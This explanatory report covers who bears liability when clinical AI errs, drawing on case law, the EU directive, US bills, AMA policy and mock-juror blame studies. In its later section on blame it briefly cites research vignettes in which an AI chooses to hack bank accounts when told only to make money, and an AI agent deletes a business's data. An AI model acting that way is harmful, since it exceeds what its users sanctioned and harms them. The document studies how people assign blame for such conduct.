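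He would also face a dispute over whether software counts as a product, a question that has divided American courts. Developers have another defence if their device passed the strictest federal review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that such approval blocks many claims under state law. Programs that read head scans usually reach the market by an easier route, so their makers can seldom use this defence.

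The learned intermediary doctrine limits claims about warnings. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the developer told the radiologist clearly that the program often misses small, deep bleeds, it has met its duty, and the man can't sue it for failing to warn him. If it gave no such warning, he must still show that a warning would have made a difference. Testimony from the radiologist that they always examine the deep structures closely, whatever the program returns, would damage the man's case against the developer.

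The doctrine assumes that a doctor receives the warning and uses it. In a hospital, the developer may have sent the warning to a purchasing committee, and the radiologist on call may never have seen it. A court would then have to decide whether telling the committee was enough. The doctrine fits even less well when a deferring system reads a scan itself, because no doctor's judgement comes between the program and the patient. The developer also can't use the doctrine as a defence to a claim that the design was defective.

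### Sampson v. HeartWise

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (26 May 2023, available on Justia), the Alabama Supreme Court considered how far a software developer is responsible for a clinical error. Joshua Sampson was 29, and his father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect. The family wanted to know whether they had inherited it, so in August 2015 he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that licensed a heart-screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company.

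Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Texas. HeartWise employees entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to set protocols. The software labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal using only the measurements. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he had, in effect, a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle.

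His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence and fraud. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial. On appeal, HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray machine, a tool whose results doctors interpret for themselves. The Supreme Court agreed, for several reasons, that the negligence claim against HeartWise failed.

Under its licence from HeartWise, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and use accurate protocols, while the doctors had to interpret the scans and refer patients to a specialist. Alicia Sampson never alleged that HeartWise had failed in either duty or had designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiologist testified that he was not criticising HeartWise. He said that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic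 should never have put a 29-year-old through it. Her allegations also concerned medical care, which falls under Alabama's malpractice statute, and she had conceded that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise.

The court did, however, revive the fraud claim against the developer. In Alabama, such a claim can cover even an innocent misstatement. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the court held that a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. One justice disagreed, partly because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he had heard about it from his sister. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims, and sent the case back.

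*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) leaves out a good deal when it reports that the developer was not liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors. The ruling doesn't mean that a developer can avoid liability for a bad model by adding a sentence to its licence. If the man with the missed bleed sued in Alabama, he would need to allege that the model itself was faulty and find an expert who could prove it. He should also keep the developer's advertisements.

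### Contracts that move the loss

The hospital and the developer can agree in advance who will pay for a claim. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the man $1 million. If the developer has indemnified the hospital, the hospital can recover the money from the developer. If the hospital has indemnified the developer, the hospital may have to pay even when the court blames the model. Many contracts also cap what the developer owes. With a $50,000 cap, the hospital would recover $50,000 and pay the other $950,000 itself.

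The developer usually writes the first draft of the contract. A lawyer quoted by Healio (2024) advises medical practices to "push back hard" and demand an indemnity for errors in the system's output. In *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects vendors to resist broad indemnities, especially where they use the data to improve models for other clients. A large hospital can negotiate, but a doctor working alone generally has to accept the terms or do without the software. In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), a psychiatrist found that clinical products routinely carry disclaimers such as "not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent any disease", and interprets them as showing who will be liable.

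These terms bind the parties that signed them. The man signed nothing with the developer, so its contract with the hospital normally can't remove his right to sue either of them, although *Sampson* shows that the contract can influence what a court thinks each had agreed to do. An indemnity also protects the hospital only as far as the company that gave it can pay, so a hospital that relies on a start-up's promise should ask to see its insurance.

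### The EU's new product rules

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the supplier installs it on a hospital computer or runs it remotely. Free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt. Software placed on the market earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

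Under the new directive, the developer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the developer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the instructions, the foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so. That seems to apply to a program for finding bleeds, but one miss wouldn't prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a program to find every bleed. The man would have a stronger case if he showed that the program missed far more small bleeds than its instructions suggested. The existence of a better program doesn't prove a defect on its own.

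The man also gets help with evidence. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, such as its test results on small bleeds, while protecting trade secrets. He still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the program breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
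- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the program was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the man has shown that what he alleges is likely, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

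Under the directive, the developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a third party, such as the radiologist, also contributed to the harm. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation in *Benavides*. The developer also can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, though it can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The directive doesn't cover the radiologist's own negligence, which remains a matter for national law.

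Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, the man can't normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. He would have to sue under the older national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

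The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. EU law therefore gives no such presumption to a patient who sues the hospital over how it used the model.

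### Bills in Congress

Two American bills would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, as long as the developers publish specified information about how their models work and where they fail. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings.

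Under the first bill, a developer that had disclosed the model's weakness on small bleeds could leave the radiologist and the hospital to face the claim. The second bill would settle whether software is a product. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault.

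### The dispute of autumn 2026

In late October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that technology companies should be responsible for the safety of medical devices built on generative AI because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). On 29 October (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*), the AMA followed with its framework of separate duties for each party. The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

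Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for harmful errors.

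The AMA's main reason is that physicians often can't check what the system has done. A program might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the physician might be unable to verify. In a submission on the federal government's AI plan, the AMA had also argued that worry about liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and stated its policy of limiting their liability for AI errors. Mello and Guha (2024) similarly argue that hospitals may become too cautious about useful tools if they overestimate the legal risk.

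Like the AMA, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because a hospital can't easily find flaws in a model whose workings it can't inspect. They have less reason to welcome the proposal on required products, which would move claims from physicians to hospitals. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and answer for them. He told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that the care provider is now liable in most states. Hospitals also fear that an agent could expose patients' private records.

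Device makers are more concerned about regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices, and opposes monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's risk. The companies that build the AI make much the same argument as HeartWise did. They don't examine the patient, choose who is tested or decide on treatment, and they can't stop a clinic from using a program on the wrong people. That argument is good when the clinic made the mistake, as Alicia Sampson's own cardiologist thought it had, but it doesn't address a fault in the model.

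The AMA is right to ask for disclosure, since neither a radiologist nor a hospital can allow for a weakness that only the developer knows about. Its request for protection is harder to judge because much depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require a radiologist to read every image, one who signs "no bleed" without looking hasn't used the program as intended and should get no protection. But if the law protected any radiologist who opened the program and copied its answer, radiologists would have less reason to look at the image. Opinions differ even within the profession. One speaker in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also demanded more openness from developers.

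### Whoever can best prevent the harm

The AMA bases its position on a principle it has held for years, that liability belongs with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then its president, cited the principle in an interview circulated by AAPM (2023), the American association of medical physicists. He was opposing a federal proposal that he said would make physicians solely liable for relying on an algorithm. In a later interview with TechNation, he said the best-placed party will often be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology.

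The principle works well when one party can prevent an error much more easily than anyone else. Only the developer can retrain the model, and only the clinic could have noticed that a 29-year-old didn't belong in a screening programme for people in their fifties. The principle is less helpful when several parties must each take care, as they usually must when a model and a human share a prediction.

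Suppose missed bleeds at one hospital cause $120,000 of harm a year. The developer could do extra testing for $30,000 a year, which would prevent $50,000 of the harm. The hospital could give radiologists more time for each scan, also for $30,000, and prevent another $50,000. Both precautions are worth taking. Assume each party takes a precaution only if it saves them money.

| Who pays for the harm | Developer tests more | Hospital gives more time | Harm that remains |
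|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for all of it | Yes | No | $70,000 |
| The hospital pays for all of it | No | Yes | $70,000 |
| Each pays half | No | No | $120,000 |
| Whoever skipped a worthwhile precaution pays | Yes | Yes | $20,000 |

Splitting the loss equally gives the worst result, because each party would spend $30,000 to save itself only $25,000. Making the best-placed party pay for everything secures only that party's precaution. The last rule makes each party liable for its own negligence. If the developer tests and the hospital does nothing, the hospital alone is at fault and pays the remaining $70,000, so it prefers to spend the $30,000. The same reasoning applies to the developer.

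The AMA's framework is consistent with this because it gives each party its own duties. A complete liability shield for one party is inconsistent with this, as is an indemnity that leaves a party with nothing to lose. If the hospital has promised to cover all the developer's losses, the developer saves nothing by testing more.

Negligence works this well only if courts know which precautions are worthwhile and can tell whether each party took them. Neither is easy with a new technology, though the developer's test results and the hospital's validation records would help. Even if courts can do both, $20,000 of harm remains, and under negligence the patients bear it because nobody was careless.

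### Paying when nobody was careless

If the man's bleed belongs to that remainder, he will want a rule that doesn't depend on fault. Strict enterprise liability would make the organisation that runs the activity pay for the harm it causes, as a cost of doing business. That organisation could be the hospital, the developer or both together. Under no-fault compensation, a public fund or compulsory insurance scheme pays patients whose injuries meet set criteria.

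| | What the man must prove | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody fell below the standard of care and harmed him | The careless party, its employer or an insurer | Nothing for harm that care would not have prevented |
| Strict enterprise liability | The shared prediction was wrong and harmed him | The hospital, the developer or both | May discourage useful systems |
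| No-fault compensation | His injury meets the scheme's criteria | A fund or compulsory insurance | Less financial pressure on whoever made the error |

Strict liability would spare the patient from having to find out whether the model or the radiologist was to blame for a shared prediction. The enterprise would also have to count all the harm when it decided how many scans the model should read alone. But if strict liability applied only to AI, it could discourage hospitals from using a safer model. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss ten bleeds a year, two of them through negligence, and a model would miss six. With negligence for people and strict liability for machines, the hospital would pay for two errors if it kept the radiologists and for six if it switched to the model, although the model would harm four fewer patients. The same rule should apply to radiologists and models. The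 EU's directive partly avoids the problem by requiring a defect, so a developer doesn't pay for every miss.

No-fault schemes already exist for medical injuries in general. New Zealand's pays for injuries caused by treatment, which can include a failure to diagnose, and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays, roughly, if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. The man might well get compensation there, since the second radiologist found his bleed, and nobody would have to call the first one negligent. Under such schemes, inquiries and regulators have to make sure that somebody learns from the error. A country could also charge hospitals and developers according to their record, which would restore some of the financial pressure.

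### Autonomous tools whose makers carry insurance

A few companies already accept liability for predictions that no doctor checks. The best-known tool screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as IDx-DR, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. In the trial that led to its authorisation, it detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease.

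The system will miss some patients, and its developer carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the system as directed. The clinic is responsible for choosing suitable patients, taking usable photographs and making sure that referred patients see the specialist. This follows the best-placed principle fairly closely. No doctor interprets the images, so there is no learned intermediary, and only the developer can improve the reading. Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. The AMA now wants AI companies more widely to have a duty to insure.

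Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions, is a newer example. When its Utah pilot began in January 2026, the state required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system could renew common medicines for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The company obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability, and that technology companies may increasingly accept part of the liability for semi-autonomous uses.

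Both tasks are narrow, which makes them easier to insure than reading head scans, and an error in renewing a blood-pressure prescription is seldom immediately fatal. An insurer also has to consider many claims at once, because a faulty update could cause the same missed diagnosis in every hospital that installs it, whereas one tired radiologist harms a few patients. Together, the claims might exceed the policy's limit. A hospital that lets a model read scans alone should therefore find out how much the policy would pay in total as well as per patient.

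The difference in liability also gives developers a reason to avoid calling their products autonomous. If a company must insure a system that reads scans alone but can leave most of the risk with the radiologist when the same system only "assists", it may prefer that a radiologist sign each report, even one who has no time to read the scan. A court or legislature could remove that advantage by basing liability on how the hospital actually uses the system, much as the EU's top court considered how strongly banks relied on a credit score.

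## How jurors and the public divide blame between clinician and AI

If the 68-year-old man sued in the United States and his claim reached trial, a jury would usually decide whether the radiologist had met the standard of care. Few juries have judged a doctor who worked with an AI system, so researchers have given invented cases to members of the public. In these experiments, people judge the same mistake differently depending on what the AI system found.

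### One missed bleed, several AI results

The experiment closest to the man's case appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed in a stroke patient or an abnormality in a patient's chest. They randomly assigned participants to five conditions. One did not mention AI. In two, the AI system had also missed the problem, and in the other two, the AI had found it. One group in each pair also learned how often that kind of AI result was wrong.

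Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

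The radiologist therefore fared much worse after dismissing a correct flag. The AI's miss gave little protection by itself, since a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance with fewer than 300 people in each condition. Disclosing the error rate also softened judgements of radiologists who had contradicted a correct flag, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

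It is partly reasonable for the AI's result to affect how much blame the radiologist gets. A flag is a warning that something may be wrong, so dismissing it after a glance is worse than missing a bleed without a warning. An AI miss can also be a sign that the bleed was hard to see.

### What an error rate tells a jury

The experiment used two error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong. A juror could easily mistake either rate for the share of bleeds that the AI misses.

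*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* shows how far apart these figures can be. It examined a program used by a British company that reads scans remotely. The program missed 16 bleeds (14.3%) and raised false alarms on 69 scans without a bleed (5.7%). Those percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 96 | 69 | 165 |
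| AI did not flag it | 16 | 1,140 | 1,156 |

The program's false discovery rate is 42% (69 of 165 positive results), and its false omission rate is 1.4% (16 of 1,156 negative results). A lawyer could truthfully tell jurors that the program misses one bleed in seven, or that its negative results are right almost 99% of the time.

Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and that they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn it makes mistakes. This could explain the effect of the false discovery rate, but not why participants were also more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI. In that case, a low false omission rate may have persuaded them that trusting a negative result was reasonable.

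Jurors could excuse too much on the basis of either rate. In the British audit, about 8% of all scans showed a bleed, compared with 58% of flagged scans. A flag therefore made a bleed about seven times as likely, so the false discovery rate of 42% is a weaker reason to ignore a flag than it sounds. The false omission rate is low mainly because most scans show no bleed, and it would fall further in a hospital where bleeds were rarer, even if the program were no better at finding them. To judge the man's case, jurors would need to know how often the program misses small, deep bleeds, and whether the radiologist knew.

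### Reading the scan before and after

Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with a brain bleed that the AI correctly flagged. The radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, while in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag.

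The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. This difference is very unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.0002). In the earlier experiment, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame for contradicting a correct flag, though the two experiments involved different groups of people.

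The radiologist who missed the same bleed twice was judged more leniently, perhaps because the first reading showed that they had formed an opinion before seeing the AI output, and the second showed that they had reconsidered it. The study can't separate these two effects, because the radiologist who read twice was also the only one who read without AI. A hospital that wants to save time would need to know whether a recorded first impression is enough. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading protects the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality, as it did in the man's case.

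Reading the images first without AI also guards against looking only for confirmation of the AI's output, but a hospital could adopt the routine for show. If the second reading takes two seconds, the routine strengthens the radiologist's defence without helping the patient.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

In the radiology experiments, the AI and the radiologist both answer a factual question. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) covers advice about treatment, where a physician can also point to what other doctors normally do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer, for whom an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepted the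 advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

| Dose the physician gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times as high | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Physicians were rated 1.22 points higher when they followed the AI, whichever dose they gave, and 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. Participants therefore seem to have weighed agreement with the AI and the choice of dose separately. A physician who accepted advice to give an unusual dose was rated slightly better than one who rejected it and gave the standard dose, which contradicts the prediction by Price and his colleagues that a physician would be safer rejecting unusual advice.

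Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. Averaging the ratings in both studies in the same way gives these effects:

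| Group | Gain from following the AI | Gain from giving the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| American public, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German public | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The pattern held up among Americans, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but both effects were less than half as large as before. By 2023 Americans also no longer clearly preferred a physician who accepted unusual advice to one who rejected it. The German physicians were more lenient overall than the American public and gave at least as much weight to the AI's advice, so that advice might still matter if the question were left to experts.

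The treatment and radiology experiments can be reconciled. In both, contradicting the AI counted against the clinician. In the cancer case, giving the usual dose partly offset this, because a physician who rejected unusual advice had still done what most colleagues would do. A radiologist has no equivalent defence, because there is a standard way to examine a scan but no standard answer that is acceptable whether or not the scan shows a bleed. The double reading may have helped by giving participants some evidence of a careful method.

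A weakness of both designs is that the patient always came to harm, so clinicians who followed the AI had followed bad advice, and those who rejected it had mostly rejected good advice. Participants may have been punishing clinicians for ignoring a correct warning rather than for disagreeing with a machine. Neither radiology experiment included the cases needed to test this, in which a clinician follows a false alarm and harms the patient, for example by withholding the clot-dissolving drug from someone who needed it.

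### When people blame the human more

Outside medicine, the best-known evidence concerns cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. One drove while the other watched and could intervene. In some crashes the one watching wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, and in others both failed to avoid them.

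Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In one version, a user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings for cars come from the first study in a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, and combine blame with causal responsibility. The other ratings are for blame alone.

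| What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drove, human watched, both failed to act | 73 | 57 |
| Human drove, machine watched, both failed to act | 78 | 53 |
| Human drove correctly, machine wrongly swerved | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drove correctly, human wrongly swerved | 87 | 16 |
| User told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |

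People blamed the machine heavily when it alone made the error or chose the harmful method. They blamed the human more when both failed, or when the human had specified the harmful act. The man's missed bleed is most like the crash in which the machine drove, the human watched and both failed. This evidence therefore suggests that people would blame the radiologist more than the AI.

The machine also received less blame when a person shared control. In a second study, people gave a fully automated car a blame rating of 76 for hitting the pedestrian, but 60 when a human was supervising it, although the car behaved the same way. A developer could therefore receive less blame by adding a human supervisor, even one who seldom prevents an error, much like the moral crumple zone. Some reduction is fair, but only if the developer had good reason to expect the supervisor to be an effective check.

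The size of the effect is uncertain. When the human and machine drivers both failed, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in Awad and colleagues' first two studies, but fewer than three points more in their fifth and largest, which had 2,000 participants. Other researchers have found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues that found roughly similar judgements of humans and AI in healthcare. The real jury in *Benavides* fits the pattern in that it assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but it also awarded substantial punitive damages against the company.

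*From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) summarises survey research in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) wanted one identifiable doctor to be responsible. The physicians accepted this but objected that they don't control how the systems work. The patients' wish is a good reason to name a doctor who will explain an error, but it doesn't show that the doctor caused the error or should pay for it.

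### Where the machine's share goes

A juror who blames the AI system has to move that blame elsewhere, because the system can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as an agent that deleted a business's data. None of the cases involved a clinician. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division.

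A juror in the man's case might have assigned 50% of the blame to the radiologist, 30% to the developer and 20% to the AI. If the developer takes on the AI's share, the radiologist and the developer are each responsible for 50%. If the AI's share is instead divided between them in proportion to their original shares, the radiologist's share rises to 62.5% and the developer's to 37.5%. On a loss of $1 million, with each party paying its own share, the radiologist or their insurer would pay $125,000 more under the second method.

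Nguyen and colleagues found that in 71 of 97 answers that had blamed the AI, part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed the AI. Much of this came from keeping the original proportions of blame. But in 26 answers, the victim or the user received more blame than those proportions would explain, including 13 answers in which the victim did.

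The extra blame for victims is hard to defend, because they had done nothing new between the two questions. Blaming the user more can be fair if the user should have noticed the AI's mistake, but the juror had presumably considered that the first time. One participant gave a simpler answer: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." That makes sense for faults in the model, but not for a customer's mistake like the clinic's in *Sampson*.

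People's judgments also depend on who is included in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to their account of the hacking, people judged the user to be less of a cause but did not change their view of the AI. A radiologist's lawyer might therefore want jurors to hear about the developer's choices, even if the patient has sued only the radiologist.

### Agreeing with the AI for protection

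McLaughlin and Spiess assumed that a mistake costs people more when they make it against a recommendation. The mock juries offer some evidence for that assumption. Suppose an adverse verdict is 20 times as bad for a radiologist as a false alarm, and every missed bleed leads to a trial. If J is the chance that the jury sides with the patient, a radiologist who cared only about personal cost would report a bleed whenever its probability exceeded

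1 / (1 + 20J).

Using the shares of mock jurors as rough values for J gives a threshold of about 8% without AI, about 6% after an AI flag and about 9% when the AI returns "no bleed". These shifts are modest, but each pushes the radiologist towards the AI's answer, on top of any influence the output deserves as evidence.

Disclosing error rates could weaken this pressure or strengthen it. Telling jurors that many flags are false makes it legally safer for a radiologist to reject one. But if only a third of jurors side with the patient after learning how rarely a negative result is wrong, the threshold for reporting a bleed after a "no bleed" result rises to 13%. A radiologist who put the chance of a bleed at 11% would then be safer not reporting it, the wrong incentive for a scan like the man's.

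Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the radiologist's position in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He points out that the resulting extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone shares the cost.

In a March 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and colleagues made a broader version of this complaint. They argue that health systems increasingly expect physicians to use AI to minimise errors, although laws and regulations don't yet support them in doing so. That makes physicians responsible for knowing when to trust the AI and when to override it. Myers called this an "almost superhuman" burden, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The viewpoint also predicts that liability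 will depend on whom society considers at fault, according to Patient Safety Learning.

A demand that clinicians be right in every disagreement with a model is fairly called "superhuman." In the invented example of 1,000 scans, a clinician would have to settle all 126 disagreements correctly, often without knowing why the model had reached its answer. The law doesn't demand this, but jurors who already know the correct answer might.

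It is less clear how often fear of blame changes what radiologists report. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Most of these radiologists are therefore unlikely to be persuaded by a flag they disagree with, but they might still order another scan to protect themselves from blame, which a question about trust would not detect. A hospital could check for this by comparing how many extra scans radiologists order after false flags with how many they order for similar patients without a flag.

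### From a vignette to a courtroom

A vignette takes a few minutes to read and states the facts plainly. In a real trial, each side would call an expert to explain what a reasonable radiologist would have done, and the lawyers would argue over how much the AI's result proved. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how such testimony would change their results. For example, a defence expert could explain false discovery rates, but the patient's expert could reply that most of the program's flags were right.

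Jurors may also see the scan itself. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. AI could worsen this hindsight bias because some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, as *Radiologist burnout* notes. A mark that correctly surrounded the bleed would show jurors where to look and prove that the radiologist had been warned.

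Real jurors also deliberate, whereas these participants answered alone, and deliberation could magnify the differences. If 75% of potential jurors favour the patient, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has about a 95% chance of starting with a majority on the patient's side. If 53% do, as after the double reading, the chance is about 47%. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the 22-point gap in individual opinions would become a gap of almost 50 points in verdicts. But discussion might also expose a weak argument that most participants had accepted on their own.

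Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Lawyers still negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so the experiments may influence how much a hospital offers the man and whether it defends the radiologist. The experiments can't show how many patients would sue, which claims a lawyer would accept or how much a jury would award.
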